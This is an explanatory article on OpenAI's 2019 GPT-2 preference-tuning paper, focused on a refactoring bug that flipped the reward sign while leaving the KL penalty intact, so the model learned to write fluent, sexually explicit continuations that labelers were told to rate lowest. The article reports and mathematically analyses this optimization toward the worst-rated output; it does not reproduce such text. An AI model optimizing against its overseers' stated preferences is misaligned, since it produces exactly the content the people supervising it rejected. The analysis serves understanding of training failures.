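# The 2019 GPT-2 sign-flip bug: fluent text optimized for the worst rating

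## How OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare several of the model's texts, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and researchers then train the language model to write texts that the second network scores highly. The technique later became central to chatbots such as ChatGPT, but before 2019 researchers had mostly tried it on video games and simulated robots. In September of that year, OpenAI published an account of using it on GPT-2, a language model the company had built. In one training run, a programming error reversed signs in the quantity that training was supposed to maximize, and GPT-2 learned to write fluent English of the kind OpenAI had told people to rate worst.

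The primary source, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), addresses tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success. For example, a person can easily judge whether the next sentence of a story is cheerful, but it is hard to write a program that can. OpenAI's blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), adds a safety motive, because if people are to convey their values to machines, they will have to do much of it through language.

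### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. It does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word (GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them). Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

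To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Given a fixed opening $x$, the model defines a distribution $\rho(y \mid x)$ over continuations $y$. A model trained on a great deal of human writing puts most of its probability on continuations that resemble human writing, and very little on any particular string of garbled words.

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on a large collection of web pages. For the tasks relevant here, they first trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, so that it would continue stories in the style of fiction. They also built in a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely and so gives cleaner text.

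The rest of the training started from two identical copies of the resulting model. One copy, called the reference model or prior and written $\rho$, stayed frozen. The other, called the policy and written $\pi$, continued to learn. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for selecting actions, and here the action is writing a continuation.

### Choosing the best of four

In the two style tasks, the model received a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and added 24 tokens. OpenAI wanted the continuations to be "positive and happy" in the sentiment task and "vividly descriptive" in the descriptiveness task. Labelers hired through Scale AI read an excerpt with four continuations and picked the best. Showing four continuations instead of two makes better use of a labeler's time, since the labeler has to read the excerpt either way.

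An earlier version of the setup asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues dropped it because good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and because scores drifted during training as labelers adjusted to the changing samples. In the published setup, labelers chose the text they preferred instead of scoring each one, so they couldn't give a text a bad rating.

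These judgments were noisy. On the sentiment task, two of the paper's authors picked the same continuation about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. The hired labelers agreed with one another 38% of the time and with the authors either 38% or 44% of the time (the paper's main text and appendix give different figures).

### The reward model

A few thousand choices are far too few to train the policy on directly, so a second network learns to imitate them. This network, the reward model $r$, reads an excerpt together with a continuation and outputs a single number. Because it has to understand language, Ziegler and colleagues built it from a copy of the reference model and replaced the last layer with a new one, set at random. They then trained it to predict which of the four continuations a labeler would choose, according to

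$$P(\text{labeler chooses } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Suppose the four scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The formula gives the first continuation a 48% chance of being the labeler's choice and each of the others about 17%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices labelers really made become as probable as possible. (The paper prints the logarithm of this expression as a loss, that is, as something to minimize, without the minus sign that a loss would need. The intended runs worked, so this is presumably a slip in the text and not in the code.)

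Adding the same constant to all four scores doesn't change the formula's result, so comparisons alone don't determine the scale's zero point. Ziegler and colleagues set it by normalizing the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 across texts sampled from the reference model. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces OpenAI's original code, describes the procedure. The program scores a set of reference-model samples, measures the mean and spread of the scores, and computes one multiplier and one offset that bring both to the desired values. A text that scores 0 is then about as cheerful as the reference model's usual output, and a text that scores 2 is two standard deviations more cheerful.

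Labelers saw continuations cut off at a period, so a hand-written rule in the reward gave a fixed score of −1 during training to any continuation with no period between tokens 16 and 24.

### Training the policy

OpenAI trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the policy generated 1,024 continuations and the reward model scored them. An extra output of the policy network estimated the expected reward. PPO raised the probability of tokens in continuations that scored above this estimate and lowered it for those that scored below. To limit the change in each round, PPO gave no credit for moving a token's probability more than about 20% in the favored direction. Training ran for two million continuations, or roughly 2,000 rounds. The reward model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, so it scored 400 continuations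 for each comparison.

### The KL penalty

A policy that trained on $r$ alone could drift toward texts unlike anything the reward model had learned from, where its scores mean little. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a modified reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the continuation's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If a continuation has become 20 times as probable, the logarithm is about 3. With $\beta$ at 0.15, the starting value in the Hugging Face reproduction, the term subtracts about 0.45 points from the reward. The change is worthwhile only if the continuation scores at least that much better than the alternatives. If a continuation has become less probable, the logarithm is negative and the term adds to the reward.

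The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own continuations is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Swapping the two models generally changes its value, so it is not a true distance. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight.

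Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty:

- It acts as an entropy bonus, which is to say that it rewards variety and works against a policy that produces the same few continuations over and over.
- It keeps the policy within the range of texts for which the reward model's scores are valid.
- In the style tasks it is part of the definition of the task. Labelers judged style, and the researchers "rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality".

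The last of these mattered most in the faulty run. The instructions for the sentiment task covered mood and, in a separate rule, offensive content, but not whether a continuation was grammatical or stayed on the subject. Labelers would no doubt have rejected any gibberish they saw. But the first samples they compared came from the reference model, which rarely writes gibberish, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn to penalize it. The KL term was therefore the main thing keeping the text readable.

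### Holding the policy at a chosen distance

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, they therefore set a target KL divergence and varied $\beta$ to reach it. The target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness.

At a target of 10 nats, a typical continuation from the policy is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable as it was under the reference model. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token. A policy can move this far by modestly raising the probability of cheerful words throughout the continuation, using words the reference model might well have produced anyway.

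After each round a simple rule adjusts $\beta$. With $d_t$ for the divergence measured in round $t$ and $d^*$ for the target, it reads:

$$e_t = \min\left(0.2,\ \max\left(-0.2,\ \frac{d_t}{d^*} - 1\right)\right)$$

$$\beta_{t+1} = (1 + 0.1\, e_t)\,\beta_t$$

The first expression is the relative error, limited to 20% in either direction. If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the error is 50%, the limit reduces it to 20%, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the divergence is 9, $\beta$ falls by 1%. The penalty gradually gets heavier when the policy has strayed too far and lighter when it has stayed too close. Each round multiplies $\beta$ by a number between 0.98 and 1.02, so doubling it takes at least 35 rounds and its sign can never change.

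Preference training has since moved away from this design. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that a small fixed $\beta$ is now usual and that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term at all. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes leading models of 2026 as going through many rounds of training, in which rewards from automatic correctness checks now play a large part.

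### What the method achieved

When the signs were correct, the method worked well on the style tasks with surprisingly little data. Ziegler and colleagues had three labelers judge continuations of each of 1,024 excerpts from a part of BookCorpus set aside for testing. The model tuned on 5,000 comparisons beat the untuned one on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. A model tuned on 20,000 comparisons was barely better, beating the 5,000-comparison model 52% of the time on sentiment and 53% on descriptiveness.

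OpenAI also trained a policy using a classifier in place of human judgment. The classifier had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of cases, evidently because what the classifier learned from product reviews applied only partly to fiction.

The paper's samples illustrate the change. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. In one untuned continuation, somebody asks, "Hello, can I help you?" A tuned one reads, "He smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling". Somebody smiles in all three tuned continuations printed for this excerpt, and all three are ordinary English prose that fits the scene. This is roughly what one would expect if the reward changed the mood and the KL penalty preserved the rest.

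The evaluators came from the same pool of Scale labelers whose choices had trained the reward model, so the percentages measure success at pleasing those labelers. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". They gave no error bars for the comparisons across amounts of data, because they had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs.

### Offline and online data collection

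In the runs that produced these results, labelers compared only samples from the reference model, and the reward model was fully trained before policy training began. Ziegler and colleagues call this offline data collection. Its weakness is that the policy keeps changing after the reward model is fixed, so by the end the reward model is scoring texts from a somewhat different distribution than the one it was trained on.

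Online data collection addresses this by sending samples from the current policy to labelers throughout the run. The reward model trains once before the policy's first round and then 19 more times, at evenly spaced label counts. Each retraining starts from the reference model with a new random final layer and makes one pass through all the labels collected so far. By halfway through the policy's training, three quarters of the labels due during the run should have arrived. If they are late, training pauses until they come in. According to OpenAI, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy generated the sample.

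Collecting data online brought no measurable improvement on the style tasks. The offline and online models split the sentiment comparisons evenly, and the online model won 52% of the descriptiveness comparisons. Online collection seemed to matter more in the paper's other experiments, on summarizing news articles and Reddit posts. In those experiments, policies trained on 60,000 comparisons learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source.

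Collecting labels during training also made the software more complicated. Sampling, labeling, reward-model training and policy training were interleaved, so the researchers found it hard to examine one component by itself, and a bug in any of them could ruin the whole run. The team often noticed a decline in label quality only after a run had finished. For later work, Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model frozen while the policy trained on each batch.

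## The training run with the flipped sign

All first-hand knowledge of the faulty run comes from one seven-sentence paragraph near the end of Ziegler and colleagues' paper, the last of four practical lessons. OpenAI repeated the paragraph almost word for word in its blog post of 19 September 2019.

One of the team's refactors, a reorganization of code meant to make it easier to read or extend without changing its behavior, introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Training therefore pushed the policy toward the continuations that the reward model scored lowest. This mistake is easy to make because most machine-learning software minimizes a loss, so code that maximizes a reward has to negate it somewhere before the optimizer, and a refactor can drop that minus sign or apply it twice.

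A reversed reward would usually have produced incoherent text, Ziegler and colleagues write. In this case the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was a policy that sought negative sentiment while training still held it close to ordinary English. (It isn't obvious how reversing the penalty could leave it doing its job. That depends on where in the formula each reversal fell.)

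Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, even after the most innocent excerpt. The authors were asleep during the run and discovered this only when training had finished. They suggest that labelers should have had something like the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the assembly line. They don't describe the repair, but the successful sentiment runs must have used code with the right signs.

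### Two versions of one paragraph

The paper describes training as "still regularizing towards natural language", while the blog post describes the model as "preserving natural language". The post makes the stronger claim because it describes a result, whereas pressure toward natural language during training could still leave the prose fairly damaged. The difference matters little in practice, because both versions also state that the output was not gibberish.

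The other, more important difference is that only the paper says the model wrote explicit text "regardless of how innocuous the starting point was". The training had evidently overridden much of the excerpt's normal influence on what came next, rather than making the model explicit mainly after excerpts that led naturally to it, such as love scenes.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" relies on the KL term to keep text both coherent and on topic, but this run complicates that account. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. A sexually explicit continuation could be grammatical and even involve the same characters, but it would hardly be on topic. The KL term therefore seems to have preserved coherence much better than topicality in this run, though nobody outside OpenAI can check without samples.

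The blog post isn't independent confirmation of any of this. The same eight people wrote both versions.

### The meaning of "maximally bad"

The authors call the output "maximally bad", in contrast to gibberish. A sign error normally makes a model obviously useless, but this one trained the model to be good at the reverse of its task.

"Bad" here means bad according to the labeling instructions for cheerful fiction. Labelers were supposed to consider the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood implied by events, but to treat explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. A happy but explicit love scene was therefore supposed to rank below an inoffensive description of a funeral. The scale didn't measure harm, so a cheerful character giving dangerously wrong medical advice could have scored well.

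The policy also minimized the reward model's score rather than the labelers' opinion of the text, so its output was at most the text that the reward model would score lowest.

The KL penalty, as long as it was working, also limited how far the policy could move from the reference model, but the limit was loose. If the run had the usual sentiment target of 10 nats, the policy could have switched entirely to a kind of text that the reference model produces once in 22,000 tries, since restricting a distribution to outcomes with total probability $p$ moves it by $\log(1/p)$ nats. But it couldn't have switched to a string of words that the reference model would practically never write, however low the reward model might have scored it. Each continuation was also only 24 tokens long, or about a sentence or two.

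Even within these limits, "maximally" is probably too strong, because PPO doesn't find the best possible policy in a run of normal length. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall with a smaller, 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They used the Amazon review classifier as the reward so they could estimate the highest reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence. After the standard two million continuations, their trained policies were still significantly below that maximum, and longer training closed most of the gap. A policy trained on the reversed objective would presumably have fallen short in the same way.

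People have read the phrase much more literally. The original poster in the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* took it as a sign that a similar error in a far more capable system could cause a future worse than extinction. Another participant replied that GPT-2's output was "nowhere near maximally bad". That is true if the standard is the worst thing a machine could do to people. Ziegler and colleagues were writing about a much narrower scale, from explicit stories at the bottom to happy ones at the top.

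### What OpenAI never published

The paper's appendix prints samples from ordinary sentiment and descriptiveness runs, from summarization, and from a run with no KL penalty. It has none from the faulty run. The other gaps are just as large:

- The authors give no reward curve, no value for $\beta$ and no KL divergence. They also don't say how many continuations they read before concluding that the model wrote "only" explicit text.
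- They don't show the faulty code. OpenAI did release software with the paper, but it covers only offline data collection and works only with the 124-million-parameter model.
- They don't give the run's date, its length, the number of labels it used or the size of the model.

The task was almost certainly sentiment, because the paper mentions "negative sentiment" and the rule about explicit content appears only in the sentiment instructions. The model was probably the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI used for its main experiments with human labelers. If the authors slept through the whole run, it took no longer than a night. The paper was published in 2019, so the run could be somewhat older.

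The published description omits the KL divergence between the final policy and the reference model, and it is consistent with either a small or a large value. This is the most serious omission for anyone who wants to know what the pretrained model contributed. If the divergence was about 10 nats, the policy moved as far as the successful sentiment models did, but in a different direction. If it was several times larger, the KL penalty constrained the policy much less, and its fluent English would need some further explanation.

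The authors write that their instructions told people to give explicit text "very low ratings", but labelers in the published setup gave no ratings. The authors may have been using the word loosely, or the run may date from the earlier phase of the project, when labelers scored each text from 1 to 10. If the run is that early, the published details of the reward model, such as its training on four-way choices, may not apply to it.

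### Whether labelers saw the output

Ziegler and colleagues don't say whether the run used online data collection. They tested both online and offline collection on the style tasks, so the task alone doesn't show which one this run used.

The remark about the cord is the best evidence that labelers were seeing the policy's output during the run. A way for "any labeler to stop a problematic training process" would help only if they were. With purely offline collection, they would have finished labeling before training began.

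The authors' account of the project's history also suggests that the faulty run used online collection. They initially believed online collection would be crucial, and arranged for labels to come back quickly even in experiments that turned out not to need it. The drift in the old 1-to-10 scores also implies that labelers were seeing samples from a changing policy, so at least some runs in that phase must have been online. If the word "ratings" means the faulty run was from that phase, it is even more likely to have been online.

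All of this is inference, and at least one other explanation is possible. To track progress, the team also sent labelers validation queries, each with two continuations from the reference model and two from the current policy. The paper describes these queries as part of online collection, but a team could also use them in an offline run. Labelers would then have seen the explicit text, but the reward model would not have been trained on their responses. Online collection still seems more likely.

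If this account is correct, people were reading the output all night while the authors slept. In the published setup, a labeler who faced four explicit passages still had to pick one, and OpenAI could not have detected the problem from that choice. The validation queries would have been more revealing, because the policy's win rate on them should have started near one half, when the two models were identical, and then dropped toward zero. OpenAI may well have had that curve in its logs the next morning, but it has never published one.

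### Later accounts

None of the eight authors appears to have published a fuller account since 2019, so later versions of the story are based on the same seven sentences. Any detail beyond those sentences is a reconstruction.

The best-known retelling is a video by the YouTube channel Rational Animations. Writer (2024) posted the script, *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, that January and credited most of it to a co-author named Jai. In the opening lines, one OpenAI researcher creates an "evil AI" by making a typo. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the bug to one of "our" refactors, which suggests a deliberate change to the structure of the code that had an unintended effect. They mention neither a typo nor a lone researcher. The scriptwriters also have the researcher make the edit one night before heading home. The only basis for this scene in the paper is that the authors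 slept during the run. The scriptwriters do acknowledge that OpenAI never revealed the details, and they present the deletion of a single minus sign as a plausible guess.

The script is more misleading about the purpose of the training. In this run, OpenAI was teaching GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully, and the rule about explicit content was one line in the labelers' instructions. Safety was a long-term motive, but the script depicts the training as an attempt to control GPT-2 so that it would stop planning crimes or spreading hatred. Reversing the actual objective produces gloomy or offensive fiction rather than an evil model.

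The scriptwriters also describe a feedback loop in which labelers judge the explicit text increasingly harshly, the reward model learns from their judgments, and the reversed sign rewards the text they object to. This could have happened if the run used online collection, but the script presents it as part of the true story. The run finished without anyone shutting the model down. One participant in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* assumed someone had stopped it partway, and argued that people would simply switch off a system like this. The error may have arisen because the opening poster quoted OpenAI's paragraph only as far as "maximally bad output", leaving out the next sentence, about the authors being asleep.

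The scriptwriters did better with their guess about the mechanism. They suppose that one reversed piece of code affected both the KL term and the total reward. The KL term would then have changed sign twice, leaving it unchanged, while the reward model's score changed sign once. That would produce the behavior that Ziegler and colleagues describe.

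## Why the text stayed fluent: the signs in the objective

Ziegler and colleagues say the output stayed readable because the bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Read literally, a reversed penalty should have led to gibberish. It becomes a bonus that rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model, so it favors text that the reference model would almost never write, such as garbled text.

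The puzzle goes away if "the reward" means the whole quantity that PPO maximizes. The paper uses the word both for $r$, the reward model's score, and for $R$, the score minus the KL penalty. Suppose the authors meant $r$. Reversing $r$ alone would leave the penalty in place, and the policy would write fluent, gloomy fiction. But they say that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text", which would then be wrong. Now suppose they meant $R$. Reversing all of it gives

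$$-R = -r + \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The penalty has become a bonus, so incoherent text is what one would expect. If the bug also reversed the KL term inside $R$, the result is

$$-\left(r + \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right) = -r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The score has changed sign once and the KL term twice, so the KL term is a penalty again. On this reading, the whole paragraph is consistent.

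This is a reconstruction, but it is fairly well supported. If only the score had changed sign, the paper's description of the bug would not have needed to mention the KL penalty. If the score and the KL term had each changed sign once, the output should have been garbled.

### How one bug could reverse both

A single mistake, such as a half-finished change of convention, could reverse one term once and another twice. Suppose a programmer changed the code to use costs, which training minimizes, instead of rewards, which it maximizes. The correct cost is $-r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$. If the programmer converted the KL term but forgot to convert the score, the cost would be $r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$. Minimizing that is the same as maximizing $-r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, which is the faulty objective above. Other edits would have had the same effect, and nothing in the paper favors this one.

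The layout of OpenAI's program makes such a slip easier. According to Hugging Face, the program computes a KL term for every token of the continuation but adds the reward model's score only at the last token. The two parts of $R$ therefore come from different lines of code, each with its own sign.

OpenAI's decision to put the KL term inside the reward also mattered. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare this design with one in which the KL term is a separate loss. With a separate loss, accidentally negating the reward would leave the KL penalty unchanged, so one reversal would be enough to produce fluent text with the lowest possible scores. With the KL term inside the reward, negating the total reverses both parts, so it took a further reversal to keep the text fluent.

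### The best policy under a penalty

To see what each combination of signs rewards, let $s$ be $+1$ when the reward has its correct sign and $-1$ when it is flipped. With a KL penalty, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[s\,r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

Some rearranging turns this into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

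where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for an excerpt add up to 1. The policy has no influence on $Z$, so the best it can do is bring the second KL divergence down to zero by matching $\pi^*$.

The best policy's probability for each continuation is the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the score, then rescaled. Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference". As $\beta$ shrinks, the tilt grows and the policy concentrates on the texts with the most extreme scores. Ziegler and colleagues used the same formula to measure how far PPO fell short of the best policy, drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$.

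Flipping the reward's sign replaces each exponential with its reciprocal but leaves the reference model $\rho$ unchanged, which is why the text could stay fluent while its content was reversed. With either sign, if two continuations have the same score, the best policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for them. So if a grammatical explicit sentence and a garbled one score equally badly, and the reference model is a billion times more likely to write the grammatical one, the best policy under the flipped reward is too.

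Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes's rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possibility. Each probability is multiplied by a factor for how well that possibility fits the evidence, and the results are rescaled to give the posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the factor, and the best policy is the posterior. Training the policy then approximates the posterior with a neural network, which is a form of variational inference.

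Korbak and colleagues argue that this explains why the KL penalty preserves the original model's fluency and variety. The optimal policy is still the reference model reweighted by a reward term, so staying close to human text is part of the target. They also note that training can fail because the target is wrong or because training approximates it badly. In these terms, the 2019 run had a wrong target, because the reward that serves as evidence had its sign flipped, and training approximated that target well enough.

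The Bayesian reading has limits, some of which Korbak and colleagues list. It doesn't explain why reward tends to grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and it gives little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. PPO also stops short of the best policy, so the formula shows only the direction in which training pushes the policy.

### The best policy under a bonus

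With a KL bonus, training maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[s\,r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$. Written out for one excerpt, this is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[s\,r(y) + \beta \log\frac{1}{\rho(y)}\right] - \beta H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety that is zero when the policy always writes the same text. The sum is an average of the quantity in brackets, so it is largest when the policy writes only the text for which that quantity is highest. The entropy term is also at its best when the policy writes only one text. The maximum therefore puts all the probability on a single continuation. (Mathematicians would say that the objective is convex, and that a convex function over probability distributions has its maximum at a corner.)

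Maximizing the score with no KL term leads to the same kind of collapse. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. A KL bonus adds a strong preference for text that is improbable under the reference model, because the term $\log(1/\rho)$ can become very large. With $\beta$ at 0.15, the bonus for always writing the same 24-token continuation is about 8 points if each token had a one-in-ten chance under the reference model, and about 50 points if each had a one-in-a-million chance. The reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary text, so either bonus would far outweigh the typical differences between them.

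A real run wouldn't go straight to that maximum. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the log-ratio is zero for every continuation and neither a penalty nor a bonus has any effect in the first round. After that, the bonus rewards any continuation whose probability has risen, which raises it further. A policy that always writes one text is a local maximum, whatever the text, because moving a small amount of probability to other texts always lowers the objective. PPO also learns only from continuations the policy samples, and early on these are ordinary English.

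So a run with a bonus could conceivably have ended up repeating one fluent, explicit sentence. That doesn't seem to be what happened, since the authors describe "content of this form" after every kind of opening and would probably have mentioned such repetition.

### A toy example

An example with invented numbers shows how the four combinations differ. Suppose the reference model can continue an excerpt in only six ways, with the probabilities and scores in the first columns of the table, and $\beta$ is 0.4. "Word salad" means a string of cheerful or foul words with no grammar. It gets the most extreme scores, on the assumption that a reward model trained on little gibberish scores it mostly by its individual words. Under the reference model, the scores have a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.89, close to the mean of 0 and variance of 1 that OpenAI's normalization would give.

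| Continuation | Probability under ρ | Score r | Share with correct signs | Share with flipped reward and penalty | Value with flipped reward and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 25% | 1.5 | 94.6% | 0.02% | −0.9 |
| Neutral | 60% | 0 | 5.3% | 2.1% | 0.2 |
| Gloomy | 14.9% | −1.5 | 0.03% | 21.9% | 2.3 |
| Explicit | 0.1% | −4 | almost 0 | 76.0% | 6.8 |
| Cheerful word salad | 10⁻¹² | 5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 6.1 |
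| Foul word salad | 10⁻¹² | −5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 16.1 |

With the correct reward and a KL penalty, the best policy writes cheerful text 94.6% of the time. It is only 1.13 nats from the reference model, because cheerful text was already common there. Cheerful word salad has by far the highest score, but the policy would write it only about twice in 100 million tries.

With the reward flipped and KL still a penalty, the best policy writes explicit text 76.0% of the time and gloomy text 21.9% of the time, at a KL distance of 5.06 nats. Foul word salad has the lowest score in the table, but the policy writes it only about once in 100 million times. This is the combination that matches OpenAI's description.

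A KL bonus ruins the text even when the reward has the correct sign. The best policy then writes only cheerful word salad, which scores 16.1 points, while foul word salad scores 6.1 and ordinary cheerful text scores 2.1.

Negating the whole objective once gives $-R$, which flips the reward and turns the KL penalty into a bonus for improbable text. Foul word salad then scores highest, with 16.1 points against 6.8 for explicit text. The KL bonus supplies 11.1 of those points and the flipped reward supplies the other 5.

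The penalty is easiest to follow as odds. Under the reference model, explicit text is 149 times rarer than gloomy text. Its score is 2.5 points lower, so the flipped score multiplies its odds by $e^{2.5/0.4}$, or 518. Dividing 518 by 149 gives odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favor of explicit text. Foul word salad is a billion times rarer than explicit text and scores only one point lower, which multiplies its odds by just 12. To be as likely as explicit text, it would have to score about −12.3, or more than 12 standard deviations below average.

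Each row stands for many texts. Grouping them doesn't change the results with a penalty if all the texts in a row have the same score, because the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions within each row. With a bonus, the true result would be more extreme than the table shows, because the policy would produce only the least probable string.

### The size of β

To keep the text fluent, the penalty must be strong enough as well as have the right sign. At $\beta = 0.15$, the starting value in Hugging Face's reproduction, the best flipped policy in the toy example writes explicit text more than 99.99% of the time and word salad less than once in a million continuations. That is closer than the 76.0% above to OpenAI's report that the model wrote *only* explicit text. But if $\beta$ falls below about 0.05, foul word salad becomes more common than explicit text.

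That could happen in a run with a KL target. In the toy example, a policy that writes only explicit text is 6.9 nats from the reference model. If the target were 10 nats, OpenAI's rule would keep lowering $\beta$ until the policy reached it, and about 17% of the best policy's output would then be foul word salad. The toy example exaggerates the problem by having only six categories. Real explicit passages vary, so a policy below the target could move toward rarer, worse-scoring passages that are still grammatical. Even so, the calculation shows that the restored sign doesn't guarantee fluent text by itself.

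### What the controller does under each sign

The rule for adjusting $\beta$ works only if the KL term is a penalty, so that raising $\beta$ pulls the policy closer to the reference model. With the flipped reward, the best policy in the toy example is 6.57 nats from the reference at $\beta = 0.3$, 5.06 nats at 0.4 and 3.09 nats at 0.5. Suppose the target is 5 nats and the policy has drifted to 6.57. The rule raises $\beta$ by up to 2% a round until it is just above 0.4, which brings the policy back to the target. None of this depends on the sign of the reward, so the controller would have kept the faulty run near its KL target just as it did the good ones.

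With a bonus for divergence, raising $\beta$ pushes the policy further away. At first the divergence is below the target, so the rule lowers $\beta$, which weakens the bonus. But the reward keeps moving the policy, and once the divergence passes the target, the rule raises $\beta$. This increases the divergence, so the rule raises $\beta$ again. When the error is at its limit, $\beta$ grows by 2% a round. At that rate it becomes about 1,000 times as large after 350 rounds, and a full run has roughly 2,000 rounds.

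This wouldn't necessarily crash the program. Hugging Face notes that OpenAI's code rescales the advantages, the amounts by which continuations did better or worse than expected, to a standard size before each update. The updates would therefore stay about as large as usual while the KL bonus made up more and more of them. Eventually the reward model's score would hardly count, and the policy would be trained almost entirely to produce improbable text. But the faulty run produced text that closely followed the reverse of the labeling instructions. If OpenAI used its usual controller for the sentiment task, this is further reason to think the KL term ended up as a penalty.

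### The rule about periods

The bug may also have flipped the sign of the fixed −1 score for continuations without a period near the end. If it negated the total reward, this score became +1, turning the penalty into a small reward.

Under the flipped reward, omitting the final period would have lowered the reward for any text that the reward model scores below −1, including explicit text. In the toy example, an explicit continuation receives 4 points if it ends properly and 1 if it lacks a period. So whether or not the bug affected the period rule, training favored ending the worst sentences with a period. This would have helped keep them looking like sentences, but it wouldn't have ensured that the words before the period made sense.

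### Slips of the same kind in print

Sign errors are easy to make and overlook, even in careful writing on this subject. Hugging Face's article on OpenAI's code defines the KL amount for a token as its log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The article calls the KL term a penalty, but it multiplies this amount by $\beta$ and *adds* it to the score, so the term as written is a bonus. In the article's example, training has made the last of three tokens 1.9 times as probable as before, the KL amounts add up to 0.26, and the score is 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.15, adding the term gives a total of 0.44, while subtracting it gives 0.36.

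Released code confirms that the text is wrong. In verl, ByteDance's open-source training library, the function that computes rewards uses the same definition and subtracts the term. The documentation of TRL, a training library from Hugging Face itself, also subtracts it. The reproduction's learning curves closely matched those of OpenAI's program, which would hardly be possible if its code added the term as a bonus. The error is therefore almost certainly only in the text.

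The 2019 paper's formula for the reward model's loss is missing a minus sign. A program that minimized the loss as printed would train the reward model to give the labelers' choices the lowest scores. The policy would then maximize this inverted reward with its KL penalty intact, and would write fluent text of the kind labelers avoided. OpenAI saw this result, but the paper's description of the bug points to a different cause.

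Korbak and colleagues also make a slip in their example of a model that never curses. They multiply the reference model's probability for each text by 1 if the text contains a curse and by 0 if it doesn't, then rescale. The two factors are swapped, so a model that followed the printed formula would curse in every text it writes, in otherwise normal English.

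## Why the output was sexually explicit

Because the score was flipped while the KL penalty still worked, training rewarded fluent text that the reward model scored low. Many kinds of text fit that description, including deathbed scenes and racist insults. Whether GPT-2 ended up producing sexual text or another kind depended on which kinds the reward model scored lowest and how often the reference model already produced each one.

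### The rule against explicit text

The sentiment instructions classify sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and prohibit choosing it: "Do not choose it even if it expresses a positive attitude."

Ziegler and colleagues didn't test their explanation that this rule led to the explicit output, but nothing else in the task seems to single out sex. Love scenes are often happy, so without the rule, labelers would sometimes have picked one as the most positive of four continuations. The flipped run would then probably have moved toward grief and violence instead. In the descriptiveness task, which had no such rule, the same bug would presumably have produced flat prose with few physical details.

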